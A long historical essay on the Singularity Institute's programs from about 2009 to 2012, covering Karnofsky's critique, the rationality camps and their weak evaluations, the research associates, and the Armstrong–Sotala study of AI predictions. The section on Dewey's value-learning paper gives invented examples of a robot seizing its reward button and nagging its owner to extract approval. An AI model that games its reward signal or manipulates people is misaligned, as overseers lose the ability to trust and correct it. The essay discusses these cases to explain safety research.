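The fellows were also thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many planets. One explanation is that some step between lifeless matter and a species that spreads through space is extremely unlikely. If humanity has already passed that step, such as the evolution of nervous systems, it has been lucky. If the step lies ahead, most species that reach roughly humanity's stage die out or never spread through space. The staff said the fellows were interested in what the paradox implied about humanity's chances of colonising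 the stars, but did not say what the fellows had concluded.

### Karnofsky's objection

Karnofsky told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk, but he doubted that they had the right people. He saw few achievements he would call "impressive", meaning things that many had tried to do and few had managed. Patents, publications or commercially viable inventions would have counted.

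He didn't think the work strictly required any of these. He argued that people with rare insight and ability should be able to turn them into something outsiders could recognise, and that trying to do so would hold the staff accountable to more than their own intuitions.

The staff accepted much of this. They said they had often changed course, and that Flare, Yudkowsky's programming language, for example, might have become impressive if he hadn't decided it was the wrong problem. This was a weak excuse in 2011, because the Institute had cancelled Flare in 2003, and it doesn't explain why two summer programs and more than a year of visiting fellows had produced so little in print.

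They also pointed to their push to publish in academic journals, and said that Vassar's proposed panel of experts would be another way to show competence. De Blanc had by then submitted a paper to the conference at Google. So far, though, the conference papers had all gone to meetings on computing and philosophy, as Karnofsky had complained. The program's design was part of the trouble, because visiting fellows initially stayed for three months at most. That is long enough to write three pages with an experienced co-author, but rarely long enough to do original research and publish it in a journal.

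The staff were less willing to give way on patents and inventions, because anything generally useful for building AI might help someone else build a dangerous one first. Karnofsky suggested harmless applications such as speech recognition and translation. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing it. Secrecy is a fair reason for not selling AI software, but it doesn't explain the missing papers on decision theory, a subject Salamon's December 2009 call had listed among the "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI".

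Some people had told Karnofsky that he didn't need to believe in the team, because even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify the project. He called this a Pascal's mugging and rejected it. The staff said they agreed with him and didn't use the argument themselves. Salamon's case to Mike Blume two years earlier had come fairly close to it, though the one-in-a-thousand chance she cited is far from infinitesimal. Without that argument, the case for the project depended on the quality of the team, and the staff conceded that an outsider could reasonably wait for proof of it. Karnofsky said he would watch for more evidence, and in May 2012 he published a critique of the Institute.

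## The Rationality Boot Camp of summer 2011

In February 2011, Jasen Murray told Karnofsky that a "Rationality Bootcamp" would follow the visiting fellows program. The Institute advertised it on LessWrong in March, in a post titled *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011). Murray evidently wrote the post, since commenters treated him as the organiser. He wrote that the Institute had learned a lot from the fellowship and would now "try something different".

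Salamon's advertisement for the fellowship in December 2009 had invited people to "join in our projects" and to learn along the way. Murray's post about the boot camp listed no projects. Participants would get up, meditate, cook, attend lectures, exercise and practise mental skills together, six days a week for ten weeks. He described the camp as the program universities would run "if they actually wanted to teach you how to think".

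The skills included betting at the right odds and using what other people know. Participants would meditate to improve their focus, and they would build social courage through Rejection Therapy, which means making requests that one expects people to refuse. They would learn to draw, partly to notice details and partly to find out that they could do something they had thought required innate talent. They would change games every few days to get used to novelty, and some would end the summer at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert.

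### Getting in

Applicants had to have read at least some of Yudkowsky's Sequences. They filled in an online form by midnight on 8 April. The form asked about their degrees, jobs and accomplishments, and for their top three ideas for projects to make the world better. Murray interviewed the promising applicants by Skype. He wanted a mix of people who had been highly productive and people who already reasoned well. The Institute paid for airfare, room and board, as it had for the fellows.

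The application form sent people to the software company's sign-up page after they pressed "submit", so several assumed it had failed and tried again. One thought the Institute had either five copies of his application or none. Another had applied within a day of the announcement and had still heard nothing in late April. He had once spent months pestering the Institute about a fellowship application. Salamon apologised for the earlier silence and promised to tell people their results in future.

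She also said that the Boot Camp could take at most ten participants. They lived in a house in Berkeley. One of them later described living with ten other people, so either the Institute took an eleventh participant or a staff member lived there too.

The main objection in the comments on the announcement was to the camp's length. One reader assumed 11 hours of training a day, as in the US Army, and calculated that ten weeks would come to 660 hours. A standard university course has about 42 hours of classes, so the Institute would have to fill the equivalent of a course and a half every week. His suggestion to try a week or two first was good, though the real timetable was probably lighter, since the first three days had two or three classes each.

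Few people with jobs could go. When a freelancer asked about keeping some work, the organisers said the course would be "all-consuming". A married engineer thought it suited only students, the unemployed and people with very flexible jobs. A commenter who had known the visiting fellows replied that most of them had also been students or unemployed. A friend of his had found the fellows neither very practical nor very interested in results.

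Other readers worried about pressure, and one asked whether participants could refuse an exercise. The organisers hadn't decided, but one possibility was to describe the activities in advance and give everybody a fixed number of refusals.

Murray also promised A/B tests, in which each half of the group does a different version of an exercise and the teachers compare the results. With ten people, each half would have five, few enough for one quick learner to change the outcome. A commenter argued that school mathematics tests measure whether students can solve tidy problems, but not whether they can recognise a real situation that calls for mathematics. A rationality test could likewise measure skill at trick questions without showing whether anyone had got better at changing their own behaviour.

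### The first classes

At least two people blogged about the course. One described the classes of 8 to 10 June in *The first four days* (2011), written that Sunday.

Murray taught the first class, on meditation. After a talk of about an hour, participants practised noticing their breath, then physical sensations, thoughts and emotions. They were to meditate for half an hour a day for the rest of the summer. The second class was on nonviolent communication, a method of describing what one observes and feels without judging anyone. The blogger was suspicious of it because the presenter made strong claims that few published studies supported.

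On Thursday the participants went out into Berkeley for Rejection Therapy. The blogger asked strangers to swap T-shirts and at least three shops for free ice cream. The game was fun, though it's hard to see how it helped someone who had little trouble playing it but was too shy to ask a pharmacist about mosquito bites. Other participants asked passers-by for money, which the blogger disliked, not wanting to live in a town where people did that.

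In a comment on Murray's announcement, someone who had tried similar exercises made a better case for them. He had often expected a refusal and found that the other person was pleased to be asked, so he learned that he had been misjudging people. This only works when the person asking cares about the request. Getting an unwanted T-shirt from a stranger teaches less and inconveniences the stranger.

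Salamon taught two games that afternoon, using cards with obscure trivia questions. In the first, everyone guessed an answer privately, explained their reasoning to the group and guessed again. For example, someone who guessed that the first woman went into orbit in 1975 might hear that the Soviet Union sent one up soon after Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, and should then move their guess most of the way to the early sixties. The blogger noticed changing their own guesses too little, but the group kept no proper records, so nobody could tell whether they improved with practice.

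In the second game, pairs defended their guesses in a heated argument, to learn what it feels like to make excuses for a belief. The blogger and a partner couldn't do it, because neither cared about a fact they could look up in seconds. But the blogger later noticed some real rationalising, and thought that hearing the idea explained might have helped.

Luke Muehlhauser taught eye contact and body language on Friday. Participants tried to stare into someone's eyes for 15 minutes, an exercise from Scientology. The blogger looked away five times and didn't see the point. Muehlhauser replied under the post that people who are comfortable with strong eye contact can use it when it helps, such as when listening.

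The blogger got the most out of another Friday class, in which people gave their actual reasons for holding a belief. Someone who thinks a text is in Arial may believe it because it looks like other text that people have called Arial. Checking the font menu afterwards would justify the belief but wouldn't be the reason for it. The last class was on learning to want what one thinks one should want. Later weeks were to include cognitive behavioural therapy, drawing and more social skills.

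The blogger expected to benefit from living with bright people who wanted to learn how to think, but was "slightly skeptical" about learning much from the lessons. The blogger had read all of LessWrong from the beginning, so much of the material was familiar, and had only three days on which to base a judgment.

Salamon answered that people learn more easily if they try an exercise wholeheartedly and judge it later. She also said that if the Boot Camp worked, it would work through participants "actively shaping it". That is reasonable advice to a student, but it makes a course hard to judge, since the teachers can blame any failure on the student's attitude. She was frank, however, that the Institute was running the Boot Camp mostly to learn how to run such programs.

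### The one-week camp

The Institute had by then tried a shorter course, which it announced only after applications for the Boot Camp had closed. The Boot Camp's rental came with a free week at the beginning, and many readers had said they could spare a week but not a summer. In *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), the Institute invited them to Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June.

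Salamon, Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani were the advertised instructors. They planned 16 three-hour sessions, with eight on rationality, five on social effectiveness and three on existential risk. Participants would practise rough numerical estimates, apply probability to daily life and go shopping for clothes. The Institute provided beds and meals, but most people paid for their own travel.

The camp drew 91 applications within about four days, far more than the early response to the December 2009 call for fellows, and 112 in total for just over 20 places. The new form took ten minutes and the camp lasted a week, so the Institute was asking much less of applicants, but it could also be much more selective. Salamon later said it admitted the 25 people it most wanted. Young applicants were less likely to get in because they had fewer accomplishments. One participant remembered Muehlhauser saying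 that the organizers had also tried to pick fairly extroverted people.

The Institute said it was paying because it needed effective people who could do research on existential risk, fund it or use their influence. Brandon Reinhart, the game developer who had reviewed its finances, attended and found that few participants were strongly committed to the subject and many were sceptical of it. He thought the staff went "almost too light" on AI.

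### Measuring the results

On the last day of the one-week camp, participants filled in an anonymous survey. The Institute published many of the results, including these from *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), its advertisement for the following year:

| Question, answered from 0 to 10 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Will your life go significantly differently because you came? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
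| Has your epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Did you like spending time with the other participants? | 9 | 8.8 |

People clearly enjoyed themselves, but the 7 for rationality is much weaker evidence that their reasoning improved. One reader pointed out that people give a median of about 7 to almost anything, and the organisers admitted that ratings at their own weekly sessions hardly changed with how much people seemed to enjoy them. The participants were also judging their own reasoning after a week with people they liked. The organisers said they couldn't simply use the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers, before and after a camp. People who have seen such questions once are likely to do better the second time even if their thinking hasn't improved.

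Muehlhauser called the camp a success. In August, Yudkowsky asked for donations towards Muehlhauser's salary in *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* (2011), mentioning that Muehlhauser had taught at both camps. One reader repeatedly asked for evidence of the camp's success. After a long and bad-tempered argument, Muehlhauser offered to say, accurately, that participants had liked the camp and that evidence of its effects was still to come.

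A defender argued in *Mini-camp was indeed awesome, and so was Luke (just add Bayes)* that readers didn't have to wait for numbers, because they could ask whether the praise was more likely if the camp had succeeded or if it had failed. This is the right question, but the answer depends on how often people praise a camp that does them no lasting good. If 95% of effective camps and 80% of ineffective ones get reviews like these, someone who began with even odds should put the chance that the camp was effective at about 54%. A former visiting fellow gave a reason to think the figure for ineffective camps is high. He too had left the Institute feeling that his life would change, and most of the effects had faded within months, though he remained somewhat happier.

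Almost a year later, some participants reported specific changes. Reinhart had practised the guitar for 415 hours, using what he had learned about motivation. A doctoral student had gone from about five hours of research a day to ten and had changed advisers, though he had also taught some of the sessions. Another participant praised the camp but said it became disorganised towards the end and had too much material and not enough practice. These accounts are better evidence than the ratings, but the participants who wrote them were volunteers, and nobody knows what they would have done without the camp.

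To find out whether the camp helped, the Institute had participants and a comparison group complete a long survey on income, happiness, anxiety and relationships, which they were to repeat a year later. The comparison group consisted of applicants who had passed the first screening but not the last. Because the Institute had admitted the applicants who impressed it most, the participants might well have done better over the year even without the camp. Salamon said the organisers had considered admitting people at random but wanted their favourites.

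She had also noted which rejected applicants came closest to getting in. If they did no better over the year than the other rejected applicants, while the participants did much better than both groups, the camp would be a more likely explanation for the difference than the selection. There were probably too few of these close applicants for a firm answer.

In spring 2012 Yudkowsky said that work on the one-week camp's follow-up would not start until the Institute hired an assistant. No results seem to have appeared. For the later camps of summer 2012, the organisers randomised some admissions and surveyed both the applicants they admitted and those they did not again about a year later.

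The Boot Camp is even less well documented. The organisers promised to write a detailed curriculum and an account of what went wrong, and expected to publish most of both. They seem to have published neither, nor any results from the A/B tests. Yudkowsky said a participant had volunteered to do a one-year follow-up, but no results from that have been published either.

He did say that the Boot Camp had been less successful than the one-week camp. A participant in the longer course thought this was because the people who could spare a whole summer were younger and had less going on in their lives, and because the crowded house became unpleasant after a few weeks. Someone else objected that this explained why people enjoyed it less, but not why they would learn less. Someone replying from the Institute's side blamed the performance of some unnamed managers. Without measurements, we cannot choose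 between these explanations. Another Boot Camp participant said that some of the ten weeks had been filler, but that there had been enough good material for at least one week.

### From projects to training

The change gave participants more guidance and less freedom. Some visiting fellows had struggled to decide what to do all day, and the Boot Camp provided a timetable and teachers. But a fellow who learned little might still leave behind a paper or a working website. If the Boot Camp failed to improve its participants, the Institute gained very little from the summer except experience of running a course. The Institute had also closed the program whose members were doing much of its work on Friendly AI theory.

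The Institute continued the training in shorter camps. In 2012 it advertised two three-day camps at $650 and one eight-day camp at $1,500, with about five hours of classes a day, mostly exercises. The organisers said even these prices wouldn't cover the costs in the long run, since each camp took about five full-time staff more than a month to prepare.

There is no sign that a residential fellowship resumed before the end of 2012.

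## The research associates, from 2011

The residential programs were expensive because the Institute housed and fed everyone who came. In 2011 it started a research associate program for people who stayed at home. Associates drew no salary, but the Institute could pay for their travel to conferences where they presented work relevant to its mission. When it announced three new associates, a LessWrong reader asked whether they got enough support to do research full time. They didn't, because full-time support would have required more money. The program was attractive because it supported some extra research "with almost no increase in our funding levels".

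The Institute had spent $15,000 a month on visiting fellows. If a conference trip cost $2,000, that would have paid for seven trips by research associates, who cost the Institute almost nothing in months without conferences. Associates needed another income, so the role suited students, academics and people with jobs elsewhere.

The research associate program probably began between February and July 2011. Karnofsky's notes from February describe the staff and the visiting fellows but mention no associates. The Singularity Institute's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), dated 22 July, lists the program's launch among the Institute's achievements since the beginning of 2010. The Institute did not name the associates, but promised to add more "skilled researchers" over the coming year.

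### The plan of August 2011

Muehlhauser spent more than a hundred hours of his internship working with everyone at the Institute on its first strategic plan, which the board then ratified. The plan had three strategies: solve open research problems, find more people and money, and run the organisation better. The associates were part of the first strategy, under which the staff would clarify the open problems, look for people who could solve them, recruit associates and hire researchers, and then set both groups to work on Friendly AI theory.

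The new associates were unpaid, so their appointment, unlike the hiring of new staff, didn't depend on extra donations. They would work on AI, decision theory and related fields. If the extra money came, the Institute also hoped to offer large prizes for solving important problems and to host professors on sabbatical. The plan also called for lines of credit to cover recurring cash shortages when salaries and rent for event spaces came due. Those shortages were also a good reason to take on unpaid researchers.

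The program was weakest at its first step, stating the problems precisely. In December 2011, Muehlhauser said he would still like to write up the open problems "in all their technical detail". He had published a list of them, including how to make an AI care about the outside world rather than a reward signal. This is a good question, but a mathematician in another country couldn't start work on it without a more exact statement, while a visiting fellow could ask someone in the house what it meant.

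Muehlhauser's model for working at a distance was the Polymath Project. In 2009 Tim Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had solved the problem and a harder version of it. Muehlhauser said that LessWrong had already worked on decision theory in a similar way, though more slowly, and that the work had continued at a workshop and on a mailing list. But Gowers had started with a precisely stated problem, and much of the difficulty in Friendly AI was finding a problem that could be stated that precisely.

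Muehlhauser didn't think distance was ideal either, but the associates program was what the Institute could afford. If someone gave it $100 million, he would try to hire the world's best mathematicians and scientists and put them in one building.

### Who the associates were

MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) praised the recent output of the Institute's "research fellows and research associates" and thanked Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Salamon, Shulman, Louie Helm, Kaj Sotala, Daniel Dewey and Joshua Fox. The first six were on the staff or had been, so Dewey and Fox were almost certainly early associates. Sotala, the former visiting fellow, had just become a full-time research fellow and still lived in Helsinki, so fellows differed from associates in pay rather than location.

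In December 2012 the Singularity Institute announced four more:

- Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student at the University of Vienna, had written on LessWrong about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that pure reasoning could settle, such as a distant digit of pi.
- Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford mathematics graduate, had worked with the Institute on and off since 2007 and had twice been a finalist in the US computing Olympiad.
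- Mihály Barasz, a mathematician at Google, was also one of the eight people funding that winter's matching campaign for donations.
- Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had just won the Institute's $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended behaviour in AI.

The plan had included inviting associates, and the Institute already knew the work of all four. Herreshoff and Barasz had spent a week in November at its Berkeley headquarters, working on a Friendly AI problem with Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. The workshop was mainly a test of how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. The participants estimated that their result would be worth one to three papers, but they hadn't published it.

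Hibbard's case was the quickest. He received his prize at an Oxford conference held on 10 and 11 December, according to *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, an editorial on the conference. The Institute announced him as an associate on the 19th. He wasn't a disciple, either, having written a critique in 2005 of the Institute's theory of collective volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

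Salamon had chosen many of the visiting fellows based on an email and some promise. The four new associates had either completed work they could show or been in contact with the Institute for years. Such people were a sensible choice because nobody would be on hand to supervise them.

### Dewey on learning values

The strongest early paper by an associate, Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011), concerns the reward-signal problem on Muehlhauser's list. Dewey considered how to build an extremely intelligent agent that does what people want when nobody can write down exactly what that is.

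Agents that learn by trial and error are usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point whenever its owner presses a button. While the robot is weak, it earns points by cleaning. If it were clever enough to seize the button, it would earn far more by pressing it all day, because it only ever cleaned to get points. LessWrong's *Value Learning* recounts that Dewey argued against relying on reinforcement learning and proposed an agent that considers many possible sets of values, weighted by how likely each is to be correct.

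In symbols, such an agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | a) Σ<sub>U</sub> P(U | h) U(h).

Here *h* is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, and *U* is a candidate utility function. P(h | a) is the chance of that history if the agent takes action *a*. P(U | h) is the chance that *U* is the right function, given that history. A reinforcement learner would use a single fixed quantity, the total reward, in place of the inner sum.

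In an invented example, a robot finds a desk covered in papers. It thinks there's a 0.6 chance that the owner wants them sorted, which would make sorting worth 10, and a 0.4 chance that the mess is a filing system, which would make sorting worth −50. Sorting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14, and leaving the desk alone is worth 0. If asking reduces the value by 1 and gets an honest answer, asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. The robot asks without being programmed to, because it's unsure of its goal and the answer is useful.

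This improves on the robot with the button, but someone still has to supply P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence about human values. If the rule is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong values. The agent can also influence its own evidence. Suppose the robot could nag the owner into saying yes, at a penalty of 3, and its rule treated that yes like any other. Nagging would then be worth 10 − 3 = 7, more than asking honestly. A good rule would have to discount answers the agent had extracted, which is about as hard to specify as human values themselves.

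Dewey's paper appeared in August 2011 in the refereed proceedings of a conference on general AI in Mountain View, for which de Blanc and Rayhawk had also been preparing work. The organisers accepted 54 of 103 submissions, so acceptance was respectable but not a great distinction. The paper's later influence is better evidence of its quality. *Superintelligence 21*, from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, recommended it as "the main thing written" on value learning in AI safety.

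The associates program probably had little to do with the writing of the paper, because a draft was circulating by 25 April 2011, when the program was at most a few weeks old. On that date Tyler (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called it one of the most important papers he had recently read on the philosophy of machine intelligence. He also said that the idea was close to his own, which may have made him more generous. The program may have paid for Dewey's trip to the conference.

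### A study of AI predictions

The Institute's best-known study of 2012 examined how well people forecast AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two of the Institute's researchers, collected 257 predictions from the literature, going back to the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI*, by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sotala, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

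The study is hard to credit to the associates program, because Sotala was a salaried fellow by the time it came out and Armstrong worked at Oxford. A much later MIRI team page listed Armstrong as a research associate, but this doesn't show that he was one in 2012. It is slightly easier to credit the study to the visiting fellows program, which had brought Sotala to the Institute two years earlier.

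Armstrong and Sotala first gave a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, which someone predicting AI decades ahead doesn't get. They also distinguished grind from insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a large but familiar job will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A forecaster who extrapolates computing power to a date for AI treats the problem as grind, often without showing that it needs no new insight.

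Armstrong then reduced each prediction to one year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction. Forecasters favoured this distance in both the 1950s and the 2000s. It's convenient for them because it makes the subject seem urgent, yet they may have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

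They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions were spread evenly over the 60 years on their graph, about nine or ten would fall in that range, so there was little sign of the law.

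Their most quoted finding, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have one for predictions that rested on "expert authority", meaning expert intuition rather than a model or an argument. That column had 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts, because they had given reasons for only some of their predictions.

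Armstrong replaced the comparison with one based on the forecasters' actual fields, using an edited version of the same data:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". People trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. That could reflect inside knowledge, but few people would choose a career in general AI if they thought it was a century away.

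Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and was glad that sharing the data had allowed someone to find the mistake. He thought the broader conclusion still held, since experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and the psychological research gave no reason to expect experts to predict AI well. The table clearly shows the disagreement. The failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because there were only 15, and a prediction can fail only after its date has passed. A 1970 prediction that AI was a century away could not have been counted as a failure in 2012, however bad the reasoning behind it.

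The study is still a reason to distrust any single predicted date for AI. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) later examined the reasoning behind five well-known predictions, an approach that doesn't depend on sorting people into experts and non-experts.

### Counting the publications

In its September 2012 newsletter, MIRI claimed that its fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than they had published in all past years combined, but it didn't list the forthcoming ones.

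Staff members wrote or co-wrote all five of the easily identified works from 2012. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) contributed a book chapter on the evidence for an intelligence explosion, and Muehlhauser and Helm wrote a paper on the same subject and machine ethics. Besides his study with Armstrong, Sotala co-wrote two papers, one on the advantages digital minds would have and one on merging minds through brain uploading. Fox and Dewey may well have had papers forthcoming, since the Institute thanked them, but they were only two of eight names.

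The total for earlier years depends on what counts as peer-reviewed. Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter on AI risk, the four conference papers by people connected with the houses, and Dewey's paper already make six. If all six count, five new publications aren't enough, and the claim is true only if the associates or staff published at least two more. But the philosophy conferences may have reviewed papers only lightly. Without those four papers, the earlier total is two, and five new publications are easily enough.

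Either way, the earlier total was small. In November 2011, under *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, Carl Shulman acknowledged that the Institute was "not well integrated with academia" and had no one with a doctorate on its staff, though he named several academics who had found its work useful. The new claim also covered a changing group, so the Institute's total could rise when it hired a productive writer or gave one an affiliation, even if nobody wrote more than before.

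Muehlhauser had been less enthusiastic about peer review the previous December. He had come to the Institute wanting it to publish in mainstream journals, partly because donors would take it more seriously, but changed his mind after a few weeks in the Bay Area. He said that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts than the journals, and that publication took four months to two years and required dozens of hours of polishing. He wanted most of the Institute's output to be blog posts and working papers. By September the newsletter was presenting peer-reviewed publications as the measure of success, so the argument about donors seems to have regained some influence.

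### Whether to publish at all

When the Institute announced the three new associates in 2011, some LessWrong readers argued about whether it should release the research it kept private. One commenter asked those in favor whether they thought releasing it would lower the risk of disaster or just wanted to read it.

The commenter replied that publication could bring a dangerous AI sooner, but could also "give the world a chance where it had none". Secrecy would do more harm than good if the Institute was unlikely to solve the problem alone before somebody built an unfriendly AI. The commenter thought it was unlikely, given the difficulty of the problem and how little the Institute seemed to have produced in ten years. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky believed that the solution was only a handful of insights away, but the commenter didn't see why.

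Which side is right depends on the Institute's chances of succeeding alone. Suppose it has a 2% chance if it works in secret. If publishing brings in outsiders who raise this to 8%, but also speeds up everyone else and so lowers it by 3 points, the chance is 5% and publishing is better. If the Institute starts at 60% and already has most of the able people, outsiders might add 1 point, and the same 3-point loss would leave it at 58%, so secrecy is better. The commenter used the Institute's record to argue that it was much nearer the first case.

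The record also weakens the case for secrecy because, if the Institute had discovered little in ten years, it had little that could help anyone build a dangerous AI. The best argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone, so someone who is unsure may reasonably wait.

Muehlhauser took a middle position that December. He compared instructions for building a dangerous AI to instructions for making a lethal airborne virus, which nobody should publish, but said he would love to see a rigorous textbook on friendliness theory. This position works only if people can separate the two kinds of result. A theory of how an agent can pursue its goals reliably while rewriting itself would presumably be useful to anyone building a self-improving AI, whatever the AI's goals.

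The associates program wasn't well suited to secrecy. Its members lived away from the Institute, most needed other work, and the only expense it had specifically offered to cover was travel to present their research publicly.

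## What the participants did afterwards

There doesn't seem to be a list of the former fellows and their later jobs. The outline comes from the Institute's pages, papers, and online comments, which cover the years up to 2012 much better than the years since. In the table, "listed" means that "visiting fellow" appears beside the person's name in a paper. This is weak evidence because the surviving copies are reissues.

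| Person | Program and year | Next post | Latest work on record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Blume | Summer 2009, then stayed on | Intern at Honest AI, 2010 | Co-funder of the Institute's matching campaign, 2011 | Earning to donate |
| Henrik Jonsson (very likely the Swedish developer) | Summer 2009 | Programming job in the Bay Area, 2009 | The same | Earning to donate, as planned in 2009 |
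| Carl Shulman | Listed, 2009 | Volunteer | Institute researcher, 2012 | Research on AI risk |
| Nick Tarleton | Listed, 2009 | Unknown | At the house, 2010 | Unclear |
| Thomas McCabe | Listed, 2009 | At Yale, 2009 | The same | Unclear |
| Rolf Nelson | Listed, 2009 | Founder of Honest AI | The same, 2010 | Unrelated work |
| János Kramár | Listed, 2010 | At Harvard, 2010 | The same | Unclear |
| Kaj Sotala | Visiting fellow, 2010 | Research fellow, 2012 | Paper on AI predictions, 2014 | Research on AI risk |
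| Louie Helm | At the house, 2010 | Working for the Institute by 2011 | The same, 2012 | Other work for an AI risk organisation |
| Steve Rayhawk | Housed and paid by the fellows program, 2011 | Work for a general AI conference, 2011 | The same | Research on AI risk |
| Peter de Blanc | Housed and paid by the fellows program, 2011 | Research fellow, 2011 | Paper on changing world models, 2011 | Research on AI risk |
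| Daniel Dewey | Research associate, by 2012 | Unknown | Research for the Institute, 2012 | Research on AI risk |
| Benya Fallenstein | Research associate, 2012 | MIRI research team, 2014 | MIRI staff page, 2023 or later | Research on AI risk |
| Joshua Fox, Marcello Herreshoff, Mihály Barasz, Bill Hibbard | Research associates, by 2012 | Unknown | Associates, 2012 | Unclear |

Of these 17 people, six did research on AI risk, one did other work for the Institute, two set out to earn money and donate it, and one ran an unrelated company. It is unclear what the other seven did. Nelson is a borderline case because he hoped his book-review site would make people more rational, but the site had nothing to do with AI risk.

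None of these records extends into 2025 or 2026. Someone whose last entry is from 2010 may have left the subject that year or worked on it ever since.

This account omits two better-known people, Katja Grace and Stuart Armstrong, because including them would make the programs look more successful based on a guess. MIRI's *Our Team* page lists Grace, who found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's study, as a researcher at AI Impacts, a project on social and historical questions about the outcomes of AI, but doesn't connect her with the fellows or the early associates. It lists Armstrong as co-founder of a company called Aligned AI, but his starting date as an associate is unknown.

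### The 15 of summer 2009

The summer 2009 group is the best one for calculating the percentage who stayed on or came back, because Salamon gave its exact size. At least three of the 15 (20%) had done so by the end of that year: Blume, the Swedish developer and the intern who praised the library. The other 12 are untraced.

The 20% figure is a minimum, and all 15 could have come back at some point. Tarleton and Nelson both spent time at the house in 2010. If both belonged to the summer group, and neither was the intern who liked the library, at least five of the 15 (a third) came back. By July 2011, only Blume (7% of the group) had a definite connection to the Institute.

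Leaving the 12 untraced people out of the calculation would give a misleading return rate of 100%. The other three can be traced because they came back. Two described their summer in comments written from the house, and the third gave an interview there.

A search made years later can overstate the share of people who stayed in the field, because their names are on papers and staff pages and they are easier to find. If six of the 15 stayed and nine left, a search might find five of the six but only two of the nine. The share who stayed would then appear to be 71% (five of seven) instead of 40%.

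### Mike Blume's plan to pay for interns

xuenay's interview leaves Blume in the spring of 2010, still looking for the job that was to pay for two or three interns. His name turns up again the following year. In July 2011 MIRI announced that a group of "major donors" would match up to $125,000 in gifts from the public, and a Mike Blume, presumably the same man, was one of them.

The campaign reached its target two days early, so the donors had to pay the full amount. The list named 19 donors, counting one couple as a single donor. An equal split would have been about $6,600 each, but nobody published the individual amounts. At the program's early cost of $1,000 a month per person, $6,600 would have supported one intern for about half a year. Blume, one of the donors, had hoped to support two or three all year round. He may have given much more than an equal share, or given at other times,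 so it's unclear whether he reached his goal.

His summer helped him choose this way of contributing. Before he arrived, he had always struggled with organisation and self-discipline, and he said that Salamon and Nelson both helped him with this. He ruled out research after trying to write papers, and his work on Nelson's start-up gave him experience to show an employer. He would have had much less money to donate if he had stayed in physics.

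In August 2011, a reader commenting under *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* pledged $1,000 a month, and another calculated that 50 such donors would cover the Institute's spending at the time. Fifteen would have covered the visiting fellows program at its final cost. Someone objected that 50 was a lot, since many LessWrong readers were graduate students and some of them earned less than $1,000 a month.

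### Sotala and Fallenstein

Sotala is the clearest case of a visiting fellow who became a researcher. He told readers of *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* that part of his diary dealt with what he wanted to do after the program, so he hadn't settled on a career when he arrived. He was on the research staff by September 2012 and still publishing on AI forecasts with Armstrong in 2014.

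Sotala's stay probably made it more likely that the Institute would later give him a salaried post, though it's hard to say by how much. He lived in Finland, and the program brought him into the house for long enough that Yudkowsky sought out his company while writing. He would have found it hard to make the same impression by email. But about two years passed between his stay and the job, and the Institute could also have hired him for what he wrote in the meantime.

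Fallenstein's career is the longest on record for an early associate. She joined the research team in 2014, within about two years of her appointment. According to MIRI, she worked on logical uncertainty, the specification of safe goals, and systems that prove theorems about themselves. She also studied how an agent should reason about future versions of itself, which is close to the Institute's old question about programs that rewrite their own code.

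The staff page probably dates from 2023 or later, since it lists Malo Bourgon as chief executive, a post he took that year, according to Timelines Wiki. However, Fallenstein's entry mentions nothing after 2014, and the Institute may not have revised it for years. The entry shows that she joined the staff, but it's less reliable on how long she stayed.

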